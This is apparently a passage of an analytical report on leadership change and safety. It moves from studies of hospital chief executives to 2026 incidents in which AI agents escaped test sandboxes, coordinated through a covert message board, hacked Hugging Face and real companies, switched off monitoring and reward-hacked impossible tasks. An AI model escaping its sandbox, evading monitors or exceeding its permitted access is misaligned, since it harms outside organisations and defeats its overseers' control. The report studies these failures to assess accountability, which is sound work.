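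To separate the effects of leaders from those of their hospitals, the researchers studied 95 chief executives who had each spent at least two years at two hospitals. Enough clinical data were available for 82 of them. The standard test found that about 28 per cent of the chief executives had a statistically significant effect on clinical results. The researchers then assigned the chief executives to hospitals at random, 100 times, and the test found a significant effect for an average of 32 per cent. It was counting good and bad spells at particular hospitals as effects of whoever was in charge.

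The researchers also checked whether a chief executive's results at one hospital predicted the results at the next. For clinical measures the coefficient was −0.04, with a standard error of 0.10, so there was no sign that leaders who did well at one hospital also did well at the next. Hospital boards still tended to pay more to executives who had been paid more in their previous post, although the researchers could not find a matching difference in results. An executive who earned £10,000 more than expected at the first hospital earned about £2,800 more than expected at the second.

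The same paper includes a matched comparison of roughly 200 changes of chief executive. The researchers paired each hospital with one of the same type and similar size that had kept its leader, and compared the year before the change with the year after. Clinical results improved by 0.128 standard deviations at hospitals with a new chief executive and by 0.103 at the others. The difference of 0.025 has a 95 per cent range of about −0.07 to 0.12. If it applied equally to every measure, the top of that range would mean preventing about one in 22 deaths after a heart attack. The difference is not statistically significant, but the study does not rule out a benefit large enough to matter.

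Staff satisfaction rose more slowly after a change of chief executive, by 0.19 standard deviations. This result is borderline significant, but it would matter if less satisfied staff were less willing to report faults. *The Role of Top Managers in the Public Sector*, a later revision of the paper, still finds little evidence that top directors affect hospital production.

For boards facing repeated incidents, a serious limitation of the matched comparison is that it excludes hospitals that changed leaders several times in quick succession, because those were probably in crisis and had no good match. It also groups dismissals with retirements and promotions. Its clinical outcomes depend on decisions made by doctors and nurses, such as how to treat a heart attack, whereas a chief executive can decide whether a refinery replaces an obsolete blowdown drum. A leader's effect on major accidents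 could therefore be larger than these figures suggest.

### Failing hospitals in special measures

From 2013, England also had a scheme called "special measures", which a hospital trust (a body that runs one or more hospitals) could enter if inspectors found serious failings in its care. According to *Special Measures for Quality and Challenged Providers* (Fulop, Capelas Barbosa and colleagues, 2019), inspectors had rated the trusts that entered inadequate for leadership and in at least one other area. These trusts could get an outside improvement director, a partnership with a better hospital and up to £500,000. The government has since replaced the scheme with one called recovery support, as *What Does a Systems Approach to Quality Improvement Look Like in Practice?* notes.

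*The Special Measures for Quality and Challenged Provider Regimes* (Vindrola-Padros, Ledger and colleagues, 2022) examined eight trusts that had been in special measures or on a watch list for them. Seven of the eight had changed senior managers or board members, including the two trusts that the researchers classed as clear improvers and the two they classed as prolonged poor performers. Changing leaders was evidently not enough to determine whether a trust improved, although the improvers may have chosen better successors.

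Interviewees credited improvement to engaged senior leaders, strong involvement by clinicians and good relations with neighbouring organisations. They also said the scheme was emotionally hard on staff, some of whom saw it as a punishment. The interviews help to explain how trusts responded, but they can't be used to measure an effect, because there was no control group and the interviewees knew how things had turned out. As at Davis-Besse, nobody could have separated the effect of the new leaders from that of the other changes. In these trusts, the improvement director, the partner hospital and the money often arrived within the same year or two as the new leaders.

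The overall record was poor. *The Evolution of External Healthcare Regulation in England*, a commentary on the study, reports that of 40 hospitals in special measures between 2013 and 2018, inspectors later rated only six "good", and six returned to special measures. Hospitals entered after unusually bad inspections, so regression to the mean should have made the scheme look better than it was. Those that entered in 2018, however, had had little time to recover. The number of hospitals that left special measures would be a weaker test of the scheme, because the agency that provided the support also decided when a trust could leave.

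### Short tenures, threats and money

Two findings count against the idea that hospital chief executives left too soon to make a difference, at least to deaths and infections. They spent an average of 3.7 years in each job, and Janke and colleagues mention a senior health service manager who thought the job took five. But the conclusion did not change when the researchers extended their matched comparison by a year, and chief executives who had served longer had more satisfied staff and slightly better finances but no better clinical results. Short tenure might still matter at a refinery, where replacing old equipment can take most of a decade.

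None of these designs can detect the effect of the threat of dismissal. If every chief executive takes more care because boards dismiss careless ones, hospitals that keep their leaders benefit as much as those that replace them, and comparing the two will not reveal the benefit. In English hospitals, chief executives could lose their jobs for missing an important target. For most of the period the targets concerned finances and waiting times, and the average wait fell from 94 days to 49. Whether or not the threat caused that fall, it gave chief executives a reason to prioritise waiting times over infection rates.

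New leaders might also do better if they arrived with more money or authority, but none of these studies compared new leaders with and without this help. The money in special measures was a weak test of this, because £500,000 is about £110 per employee at an average-sized hospital.

There is a little indirect evidence about how a leader's authority affects results. Some hospitals, called foundation trusts, had more freedom from central government. Chief executives with a background in private business achieved larger surpluses at these hospitals than elsewhere, but not significantly better clinical results. Even the evidence on surpluses is weak, because the study tested 80 combinations of leader, hospital and outcome, and only seven were significant at the 5 per cent level, when chance alone would produce about four.

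### Major accidents

No study described here isolates the effect of a leadership change on major accidents, and none examined executives who left after an industrial accident, a product recall or a failure in a care home. The best safety figures are for hospital deaths and infections, which are frequent enough to count every year.

A study of major accidents would have to be enormous. Suppose a hazardous site has one every 50 years on average, and new leaders halve that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about

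7.84 × (0.02 + 0.01) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,350

years of operation in each group. If they followed every site for three years, they would need nearly 800 sites that had changed leaders and as many comparable ones that had not. Few industries have that many similar sites, let alone that many dismissals.

Smaller incidents are much easier to study. If new leaders halved a rate of two incidents a year, a study would need about 24 years of operation in each group by the same formula, or eight sites followed for three years. In practice researchers would need more, because sites differ and incidents come in clusters. They would also need a measure that doesn't go up just because staff report more, such as automatic records of how often a tank rose above its safe level.

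## OpenAI's incidents of 2026 and their causes

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. An agent is a program that uses an AI model and tools such as a web browser to carry out a task with little human direction. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a lawsuit California filed in November, summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had got into five customer datasets.

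OpenAI's staff had noticed related behaviour three times in the seven weeks before the attack. NASA and BP left known faults uncorrected for years, so their leaders had far more time to act than OpenAI's did.

### A hacking test with the safeguards off

OpenAI explained in a technical report of 26 August that the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. A model that refuses to hack gets a low score however skilled it is, so OpenAI ran the test without the filters that restrain its public products. It relied on a "sandbox", a sealed computing environment, to keep the agents away from the internet and the company's other systems.

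Agents often needed to install software, so OpenAI deliberately left one opening in the sandbox, a shared internal service from which they could fetch it. Many tests used the same login. Two models took part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use in a more restricted form, played a small part. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release.

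| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for each other on the shared service, which became a message board | No response recorded |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw this and the message board |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the shared service | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
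| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the takeover and shut the service down |
| 6–7 July | | Engineers brought a rebuilt service online; hacking tests resumed |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and built a new message board | No response recorded |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No response recorded |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
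| 19–20 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the test and connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack |

### What staff saw before the attack

The message board began when an agent could not find a file it needed and left a note asking others to upload it. The agents already had access to the service, so the agent did not have to break into anything to leave the note. OpenAI had not expected them to use the service to talk to each other. The report does not explain what the team that saw the board in late May did with the information.

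By 27 June responders had worked out that agents were using the service both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. On-call staff still advised that the test did not need to stop, even though the agents' task was to attack the targets in the test, not OpenAI's own network. OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so staff could understandably have taken an alert about hacking as a sign that the test was working.

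By 5 July responders had evidence that agents had taken over the whole service. OpenAI removed the shared login from new tests, blocked the routes the agents had used and told the manufacturer about the flaw. It resumed hacking tests on 7 July. In its report, OpenAI admitted that the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time. These leaders were dealing with a broken service and did not know that agents were also passing each other instructions.

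The message board made any single escape much more dangerous. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a way out of the sandbox. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. About two would escape on average if the agents could not communicate, but with a message board the first to escape can tell the other 999 how. Closing one exit therefore helps much less than it seems, because only one of the 1,000 agents has to find another for all of them to learn about it.

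Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack. The research model had trained while the message board was open, so some of its agents might have tried to build another one when testing resumed. A longer stop would have been more useful. If the leaders had known about the board, they might have asked how so many supposedly separate agents had learned the same methods, and might have traced those methods to the training. As with the missing pictures of Columbia's wing, one can say only that OpenAI lost a good chance to prevent the harm.

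### How the attack came to light

OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. The next day, responders found Hugging Face passwords among files that agents had stored on an outside website, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the passwords, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

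Eight days passed between the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers and the alert at OpenAI. The delay would probably have been longer if the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, although Hugging Face had enough evidence to make the connection eventually.

### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI had already had trouble with another persistent model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a system built to work alone for long periods, which a limited number of staff were using. The company had told it to post some results only on an internal chat service, but the task instructions called for publishing them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way round its restrictions and then published the results. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions.

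OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the model's failures and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. It then restored limited access. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked other agents to the attack on Hugging Face. It wrote that it had seen no serious cases of this model circumventing safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier.

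This was a precursor of the Hugging Face attack if one describes the weakness as a persistent model looking for a way past its limits. OpenAI had recognised the problem and fitted a monitor to one model by about the end of June, but the ExploitGym agents had no comparable monitor in July. BP made a similar mistake when its engineers wrote up the lessons of Grangemouth but did not correct the same faults at Texas City, though OpenAI had only weeks to apply its lesson, much less time than BP had.

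The lawsuit describes further intrusions. OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also mentions foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. OpenAI spent the following months reviewing its agents' actions and notifying the affected organisations. It had notified more than 100 by early October, according to *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets that draws on The Guardian. If that review uncovered the Australian intrusion, the government learned of it at least weeks after it happened.

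On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network limits again, and the company stopped the run. Early in October it reported that agents its own staff were using had been able to suppress alerts from the monitoring system and switch monitoring off, as Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, recounts from the complaint. The description omits how long monitoring was off and whether the agents did anything harmful in the meantime.

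OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The larger number is hard to interpret because the company reported the cases itself, they are not confirmed cyberattacks, and nobody has published how many tests it ran. After July, OpenAI also searched the records of millions of past runs for misbehaviour, so the list may be long partly because the company inspected honestly, as at the solvent terminal.

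The gap between the two numbers is harder to defend, because about two-thirds of the known incidents stayed private. On 16 September OpenAI promised to lean towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial or still under review, but outsiders cannot check that without at least a short description of each.

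### What training taught the agents

OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. Its evidence is strongest for the impossible tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Each unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. ExploitGym's creators had suggested that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI checked this in its investigation, but it is unclear whether anyone there had considered it before the test.

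Training explains why agents looked for a way round these tasks instead of giving up. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. An agent that copies a hidden answer without the grader noticing gets the same reward as one that did the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that cheating, attempts to access parts of the system outside the task, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had all increased as training went on.

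This explains the agents' behaviour well, but it raises a question about the organisation, because the records that OpenAI searched in August already existed in May and June. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of the models' written reasoning on agents that helped its staff write code, not on research and testing. The decision to start there may have been sensible at the time, but it left the most capable hacking agents with less supervision than ordinary coding assistants.

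### Were the models simply too capable?

The main cause may instead have been that the models had become able to do things nobody had seen before, which would clear the managers of much of the blame. The models found previously unknown flaws in commercial software and shared what they learned. OpenAI called the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. Any company that had tested the same models in an ordinary sandbox might have been just as surprised.

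The events of May fit this explanation fairly well, and they also resemble Perrow's system accidents, in which failures combine in a way that nobody foresaw. But by July staff had seen the agents communicate, reach the internet and take over a service, so the general danger was not new, even though the agents used a new flaw on 8 July.

OpenAI's experiments after the attack also count against this explanation. When it ran the test with the instructions and software it uses for its public products, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. An automatic reviewer that OpenAI already offered to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records examined. The company calculated that its expanded monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

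These results may be too favourable, because OpenAI knew what to look for by then and tested some of its safeguards on records of the same attack they were meant to catch. They still suggest that the company could have reduced the risk with tools it already had. It had a reason to leave off the filters that block hacking tasks, since they would have distorted the measurement, but a monitor for agents leaving the sandbox would not have affected the score of an agent that stayed inside.

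The models' new abilities were therefore probably a necessary cause of the attack, since earlier models tended to stop when they reached such limits. But the abilities do not fully explain the attack, just as corrosion explains why the valve at the solvent terminal stuck but not why nobody inspected it.

### OpenAI's plan and its critics

OpenAI is isolating its research systems more strictly, monitoring agents' reasoning across training and testing, training models to stop when a task is broken, and reorganising how it responds to incidents. The first three corrections are technical and follow directly from its account of the attack.

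The fourth reveals more about management. OpenAI wrote that strange behaviour by agents did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. It plans to define which behaviour staff must report upwards, which teams must respond, and who can pause an experiment or approve restarting it. Organisations usually write such rules when they find them missing or unclear.

One of the new rules deals directly with the mistake of 27 June. If responders to a serious alert can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas staff apparently needed a reason to stop a test before. NASA's managers had made the same mistake before both shuttle accidents, asking for proof of danger when they should have asked for proof of safety. The rule will help only if people follow it even when a pause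 is disruptive, which a written procedure can't guarantee.

Outside critics complained that the report treats the attack as a set of ordinary engineering problems. It describes the agents' actions hour by hour but contains almost nothing about what employees thought or why they decided as they did. Without this, an investigator cannot tell whether the restart of 7 July resulted from a deadline, a budget or an honest misunderstanding. The critics also noticed that the report says early signals "could" have triggered a faster response, while the accompanying blog post says "should", but this difference matters little.

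OpenAI is separately reviewing its processes, including the practices that affected how it detected and handled the early signals. This organisational part of the company's inquiry could fill the gap, but no published results had come to light by mid-November 2026, four months after the attack.

### The charge of a broken culture

David Robinson, who had worked at OpenAI for more than three years and led its work on safety transparency, left and criticised the company in an essay for The Atlantic. *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that he objected to OpenAI's habit of dealing with safety problems only when they emerge. He cited the Hugging Face attack and a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He wanted AI developers to adopt the redundancy and slow planning of nuclear power stations and airports. According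 to Moskovsky Komsomolets, he also complained that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next and could not take the care he thought necessary. Other employees have told Wired about pressure to ship products.

Robinson was responsible for the safety reports that accompanied new products, so he was well placed to see how launch dates affected safety work. That role gave him less insight into why on-call staff let a research test continue. ExploitGym was an internal test, and one of the two models was never going to be launched. Launch pressure could still have affected the test, for example by drawing monitoring staff towards products, but that explanation is less direct and needs evidence for each step.

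California makes a stronger claim in its complaint, calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. If the state can produce the policies and show who ignored them, that will be much better evidence than anything published so far. But these are allegations, and IBTimes UK notes that no court has ruled on them.

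OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Robinson partly agrees, since he considers such incidents typical of the industry, but he thinks this makes the situation worse. For a board deciding whether to replace its leaders, a shared problem also means that a new chief executive from a rival company might bring the same habits.

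### What the outside reviewers could examine

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the attack. METR is a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. OpenAI let both look at internal records, which few companies would have done so soon after an incident, but its arrangements limited what they could find out.

They could study only activity between 7 and 13 July, and only to answer an agreed list of questions. The dates excluded the sightings in May, the decision of 27 June and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They originally had two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate.

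The reviewers could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They therefore could not test whether the model would still try to escape if one condition changed, such as removing the impossible tasks. There was also far too much material for people to read in that time, so the reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. METR found that in one case the analysis had left out how deceptive an agent's conduct was, but METR had no specific evidence that the omission was deliberate.

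Critics also pointed out that OpenAI could redact the reviewers' report and would decide whether to invite them back after the next incident. This doesn't make the reviewers' findings wrong, and some were unwelcome to the company. METR concluded, for instance, that agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test scored them, a more elaborate aim than looking up the answers.

METR and Redwood studied what the agents did and thought but not what managers did and thought, which was the most important limit of their review for judging OpenAI's leaders. The Columbia investigators, by contrast, could read the emails of the managers involved. No outside body has published anything comparable about OpenAI. California's attorney general subpoenaed internal documents but, according to his complaint, received mostly public material and redacted letters. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

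### Did the faults return after a fix?

OpenAI's timeline documents one recurrence. The company repaired the shared service on 5 and 6 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. They used a different flaw, so an engineer could fairly call the first repair successful, but it was meant to keep the agents inside the sandbox and did so for only about a day after testing resumed.

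The later incidents are harder to classify. The escape of 20 September came less than a month after OpenAI had published its plan for stricter network limits. The company was still putting the plan into effect, so the escape may reflect unfinished work rather than a failed correction. The monitoring failures of October affected another of the four areas of correction. It is unclear from the published description whether agents switched off the new monitoring or an older system that OpenAI was about to replace. Switching off the new monitoring would be a serious recurrence, and much worse than switching off the older system, because the company was relying on the new monitoring to catch whatever the sandbox missed.

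### Who knew, and for how long?

It is documented that some OpenAI staff had known about the message board and the internet access for more than six weeks before the attack, and that responders had known for two weeks that ExploitGym agents were using the board. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand what this meant. No published evidence shows what chief executive Sam Altman or the board knew before 20 July.

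Not knowing about a problem partly excuses a leader who had no reason to suspect one. OpenAI's leaders had some reason, because the company had paused another model for getting round its restrictions. They also decide how information travels within the company. As in Turner's account of disasters, the people who had the warning were not the people who could act on it. BP's board had made no director responsible for checking how the company prevented major accidents, but OpenAI's board had a safety and security committee, so there was someone to tell.

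Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher who was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, says he warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor what agents think. He made the claim in October, after OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, and he believes the warnings were the reason, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. OpenAI denies this and says the three mishandled sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It is unclear whether any of his warnings came before July or whom they reached. His concern seems to have had merit, because OpenAI's own research, published in November, found that more capable models were harder to supervise, according to Boone.

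Even on the least favourable reading, the documented delay was six weeks, whereas Austin and Everett had three years of warnings about Peach Bottom. A six-week delay reveals less about how executives respond to evidence, although a technology that changes within months also allows less time for mistakes. The period since July is a better test of OpenAI's leaders, because from then on they certainly knew.

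### Do the faults share a management cause?

OpenAI's own report provides good support for two shared causes. The company monitored research and testing less closely than other uses of its models, which helps explain why nobody acted on the changes during training, the message board or the attack itself. It also had no clear rule for who should respond when agents behaved strangely, which fits the events of May, June and early July. Managers control both monitoring and response rules, so the incidents were not simply unrelated software flaws.

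Critics most often blame haste, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Tests resumed two days after responders discovered that agents had taken over a service, which looks hurried. But nobody has published an email, a deadline or a bonus target that connects the restart with pressure to release a product. A year before the Texas City explosion, by contrast, BP's own investigators had blamed pressure to meet the schedule and the budget. Until similar documents about OpenAI become public, the claim that commercial pressure caused the attack is plausible but unproven.

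The October failures may have a different cause. They involved agents that OpenAI's staff were using in their work, not in a test, and the company had promised wider monitoring by then. A shared cause is possible there too, but one sentence in a news report is not enough to identify it.

### Did outsiders find the problems first?

Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems and announced it three days before OpenAI's alert. According to California's complaint, OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In OpenAI's chronology, however, its own alert started the investigation, and it contacted Hugging Face about the passwords before the two companies established the connection. In both accounts, Hugging Face knew about the attack long before OpenAI, which was responsible for it.

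OpenAI did detect the earlier signs. Its own staff and monitoring tools found the message board, the scanning and the takeover of the service. As at Texas City, the organisation had much of the information and failed to act on it. The complaint attributes the discovery of some later cases to OpenAI and of others to third parties, but its introduction doesn't give the number for each. If OpenAI found most of the 80 itself, its searches are working better than they did in July, but if the victims found most of them, the company still cannot tell when its agents have got outside its own systems.

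## Similar incidents at other AI developers

OpenAI has argued in its defence that every major AI laboratory has the same problem, which is partly true. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The four companies have different leaders, so a shared failure would be hard to blame on any one chief executive. But the intrusions these three disclosed all happened in tests run by the same small contractor, Irregular, which makes them weaker evidence of an industry-wide problem.

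### Three more disclosures

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, began searching its records two days after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff checked 141,006 test runs and had identified three incidents by 24 July. Each began with a "capture-the-flag" test, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but the test machines had an open connection.

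The most serious intrusion happened because the fictional company shared its name with a real one. In four runs, the model Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, copied login details and got into a database. It identified the company as real and continued the attack. Another model, Mythos 5, published malicious code in the main public library of Python software to try to get a fictional company's systems to install it. Fifteen real systems ran the code within about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to get further into a security firm's systems. A third, unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

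Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company's first search had missed the relevant records, which staff found only while collecting material for METR to review.

Meta and Google have disclosed much less. Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) reports that a Meta model exploited a flaw in an outside service. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems.

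| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | Disclosed | Cause named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | April 2026 onwards | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 30 July | An open internet connection, after a misunderstanding with Irregular |
| Anthropic, fourth | January 2026 | Anthropic, August | 9 September | The same kind of misconfiguration |
| Meta | Probably May; Meta gave no date | Irregular says it told the developers in late July | 5 August | A configuration error by Irregular |
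| Google | May 2026 | Irregular says it told the developers in late July | 18 September | The same issue as at the other companies, according to Irregular |

Anthropic published its first account six days after identifying the incidents, while Google took about seven weeks after Irregular's warning to publish its own. Irregular learned of the problem from Anthropic on 27 July, so Anthropic's search probably led to the discoveries at Meta and Google.

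### One contractor, four customers

According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, Irregular is an Israeli startup with about 45 employees. It tests how well unreleased models can hack. OpenAI was also a customer, and in one of Irregular's tests an OpenAI model broke into a real website that had the same name as the test's fictional target. That incident is separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test that OpenAI ran itself.

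Suppose each of four developers has a 1 in 10 chance of such a breach in any year. If their failures were independent, all four would have a breach in the same year only once in 10,000 years on average, so four breaches would be strong evidence of a change affecting the whole industry. But if all four use the same contractor, a single mistake there can cause every breach.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why its staff overlooked the problem. They did not realise that the fictional company's name matched a little-known real domain. Models attacked outside systems in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of any hacking test are full of attacks. Irregular usually had to deliver results within 48 to 72 hours, which must have left little time to read the logs.

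Some of Irregular's other statements are harder to accept. It traced the problem to a single scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, computer scientist Alan Woodward objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Irregular also wrote in August that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google did not confirm its incidents until September. A week or more earlier, Irregular had declined to say whether it knew of other affected customers, Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

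The customers share the blame. A security expert quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) said that keeping a tested model off the internet is a matter of "basic control measures". Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that come with its public models, so it had a strong reason to check the connection itself. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence.

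Models have also misbehaved in tests that did not involve Irregular. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code to GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. OpenAI also disclosed an incident in the institute's tests. However, METR (2026) found no sign in an initial scan that agents had hacked outsiders during its own tests, so testing does not inevitably lead to such breaches.

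Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. Its researchers then reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September Anthropic had concluded that its models were reckless and tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue. Irregular's open connection let the models reach the internet, but it doesn't explain why they continued attacking.

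### Why the counts mislead

The same events can produce very different totals. Irregular counts one issue where Anthropic counts four incidents across seven test runs, one of which put malicious code on 15 systems. OpenAI's 80 or more cases of lost control can't be compared directly with Anthropic's four, because not all of OpenAI's cases are confirmed attacks, while all of Anthropic's are break-ins. Anthropic also leaves out cases in which its models exploited badly configured sandboxes without compromising anything outside them.

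A developer that runs fewer tests is also less likely to record an incident. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. An equally careless developer with 10,000 runs would have about an 81 per cent chance of no incidents. None of the other three companies has published a comparable figure for its runs, so nobody can calculate their rates.

A company also has to search for incidents. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that seemed most suspicious. The search found the four incidents already known and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. A search that could detect only 47 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20, and the designers of this one already knew what those four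 looked like.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that few developers could afford such a search, and that companies are legally required to report an incident only once they know about it. A developer that never searches therefore has nothing to report. After Anthropic's first announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Two more companies, both customers of Irregular, have since disclosed incidents.

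### How the companies compare

OpenAI had the clearest precursors, which its staff saw in May and June. There is no published evidence that anyone at Anthropic knew of a break-in before 23 July.

Anthropic had earlier signs that its training could teach models to cheat. In February it discarded three days of training after a model began to game its rewards. By spring it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and when it stopped to review them in April it found problems in more than 10 per cent. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings. To test whether flawed tasks could affect a model's behaviour, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. This makes it plausible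 that flawed training contributed to the behaviour of Mythos 5, though Anthropic found no single root cause.

Anthropic and OpenAI had different leaders, but both neglected the risks of testing. Anthropic carried out a large security programme in the spring, moving about 150 product engineers to security and related work, but it missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". OpenAI had monitored its coding assistants more closely than its research and testing. Both companies probably neglected this area because they assumed that nothing real could happen in a test. This is better evidence of a common cause than the four breaches in Irregular's tests, because the two companies made these decisions separately.

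Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to detect its incidents. OpenAI noticed after eight days that its agents had attacked outsiders, whereas Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest April incident and about seven months to notice the one in January. Anthropic did find all four incidents itself, and the two victims it could reach in July had noticed nothing. OpenAI's attack was also much easier to notice because hundreds of agents took part, while each of Anthropic's runs involved a single copy of a model that went through an open connection, exploited weak passwords and used other basic techniques.

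OpenAI also has the worst published record of recurrence, since another agent got past its network limits in September. Anthropic's evidence of improvement comes mostly from its own tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. But Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, so it may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test. Meta and Google have published too little to judge.

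On this evidence, OpenAI compares badly with other developers on the scale and recurrence of its incidents and on its response to warnings, but it was no worse than they were on the basic mistake of trusting a test environment.

### What METR could see inside four companies

The best outside comparison dates from before most of these incidents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored them. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

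METR also found that agents routinely cheated on its hardest tasks. Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at one programming task, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). So by May, when METR published its findings, all four companies had reason to expect that a persistent model given an impossible task would try to get round it. OpenAI's attack involved impossible tasks, and at least two of Anthropic's incidents began when a model could not reach its intended target.

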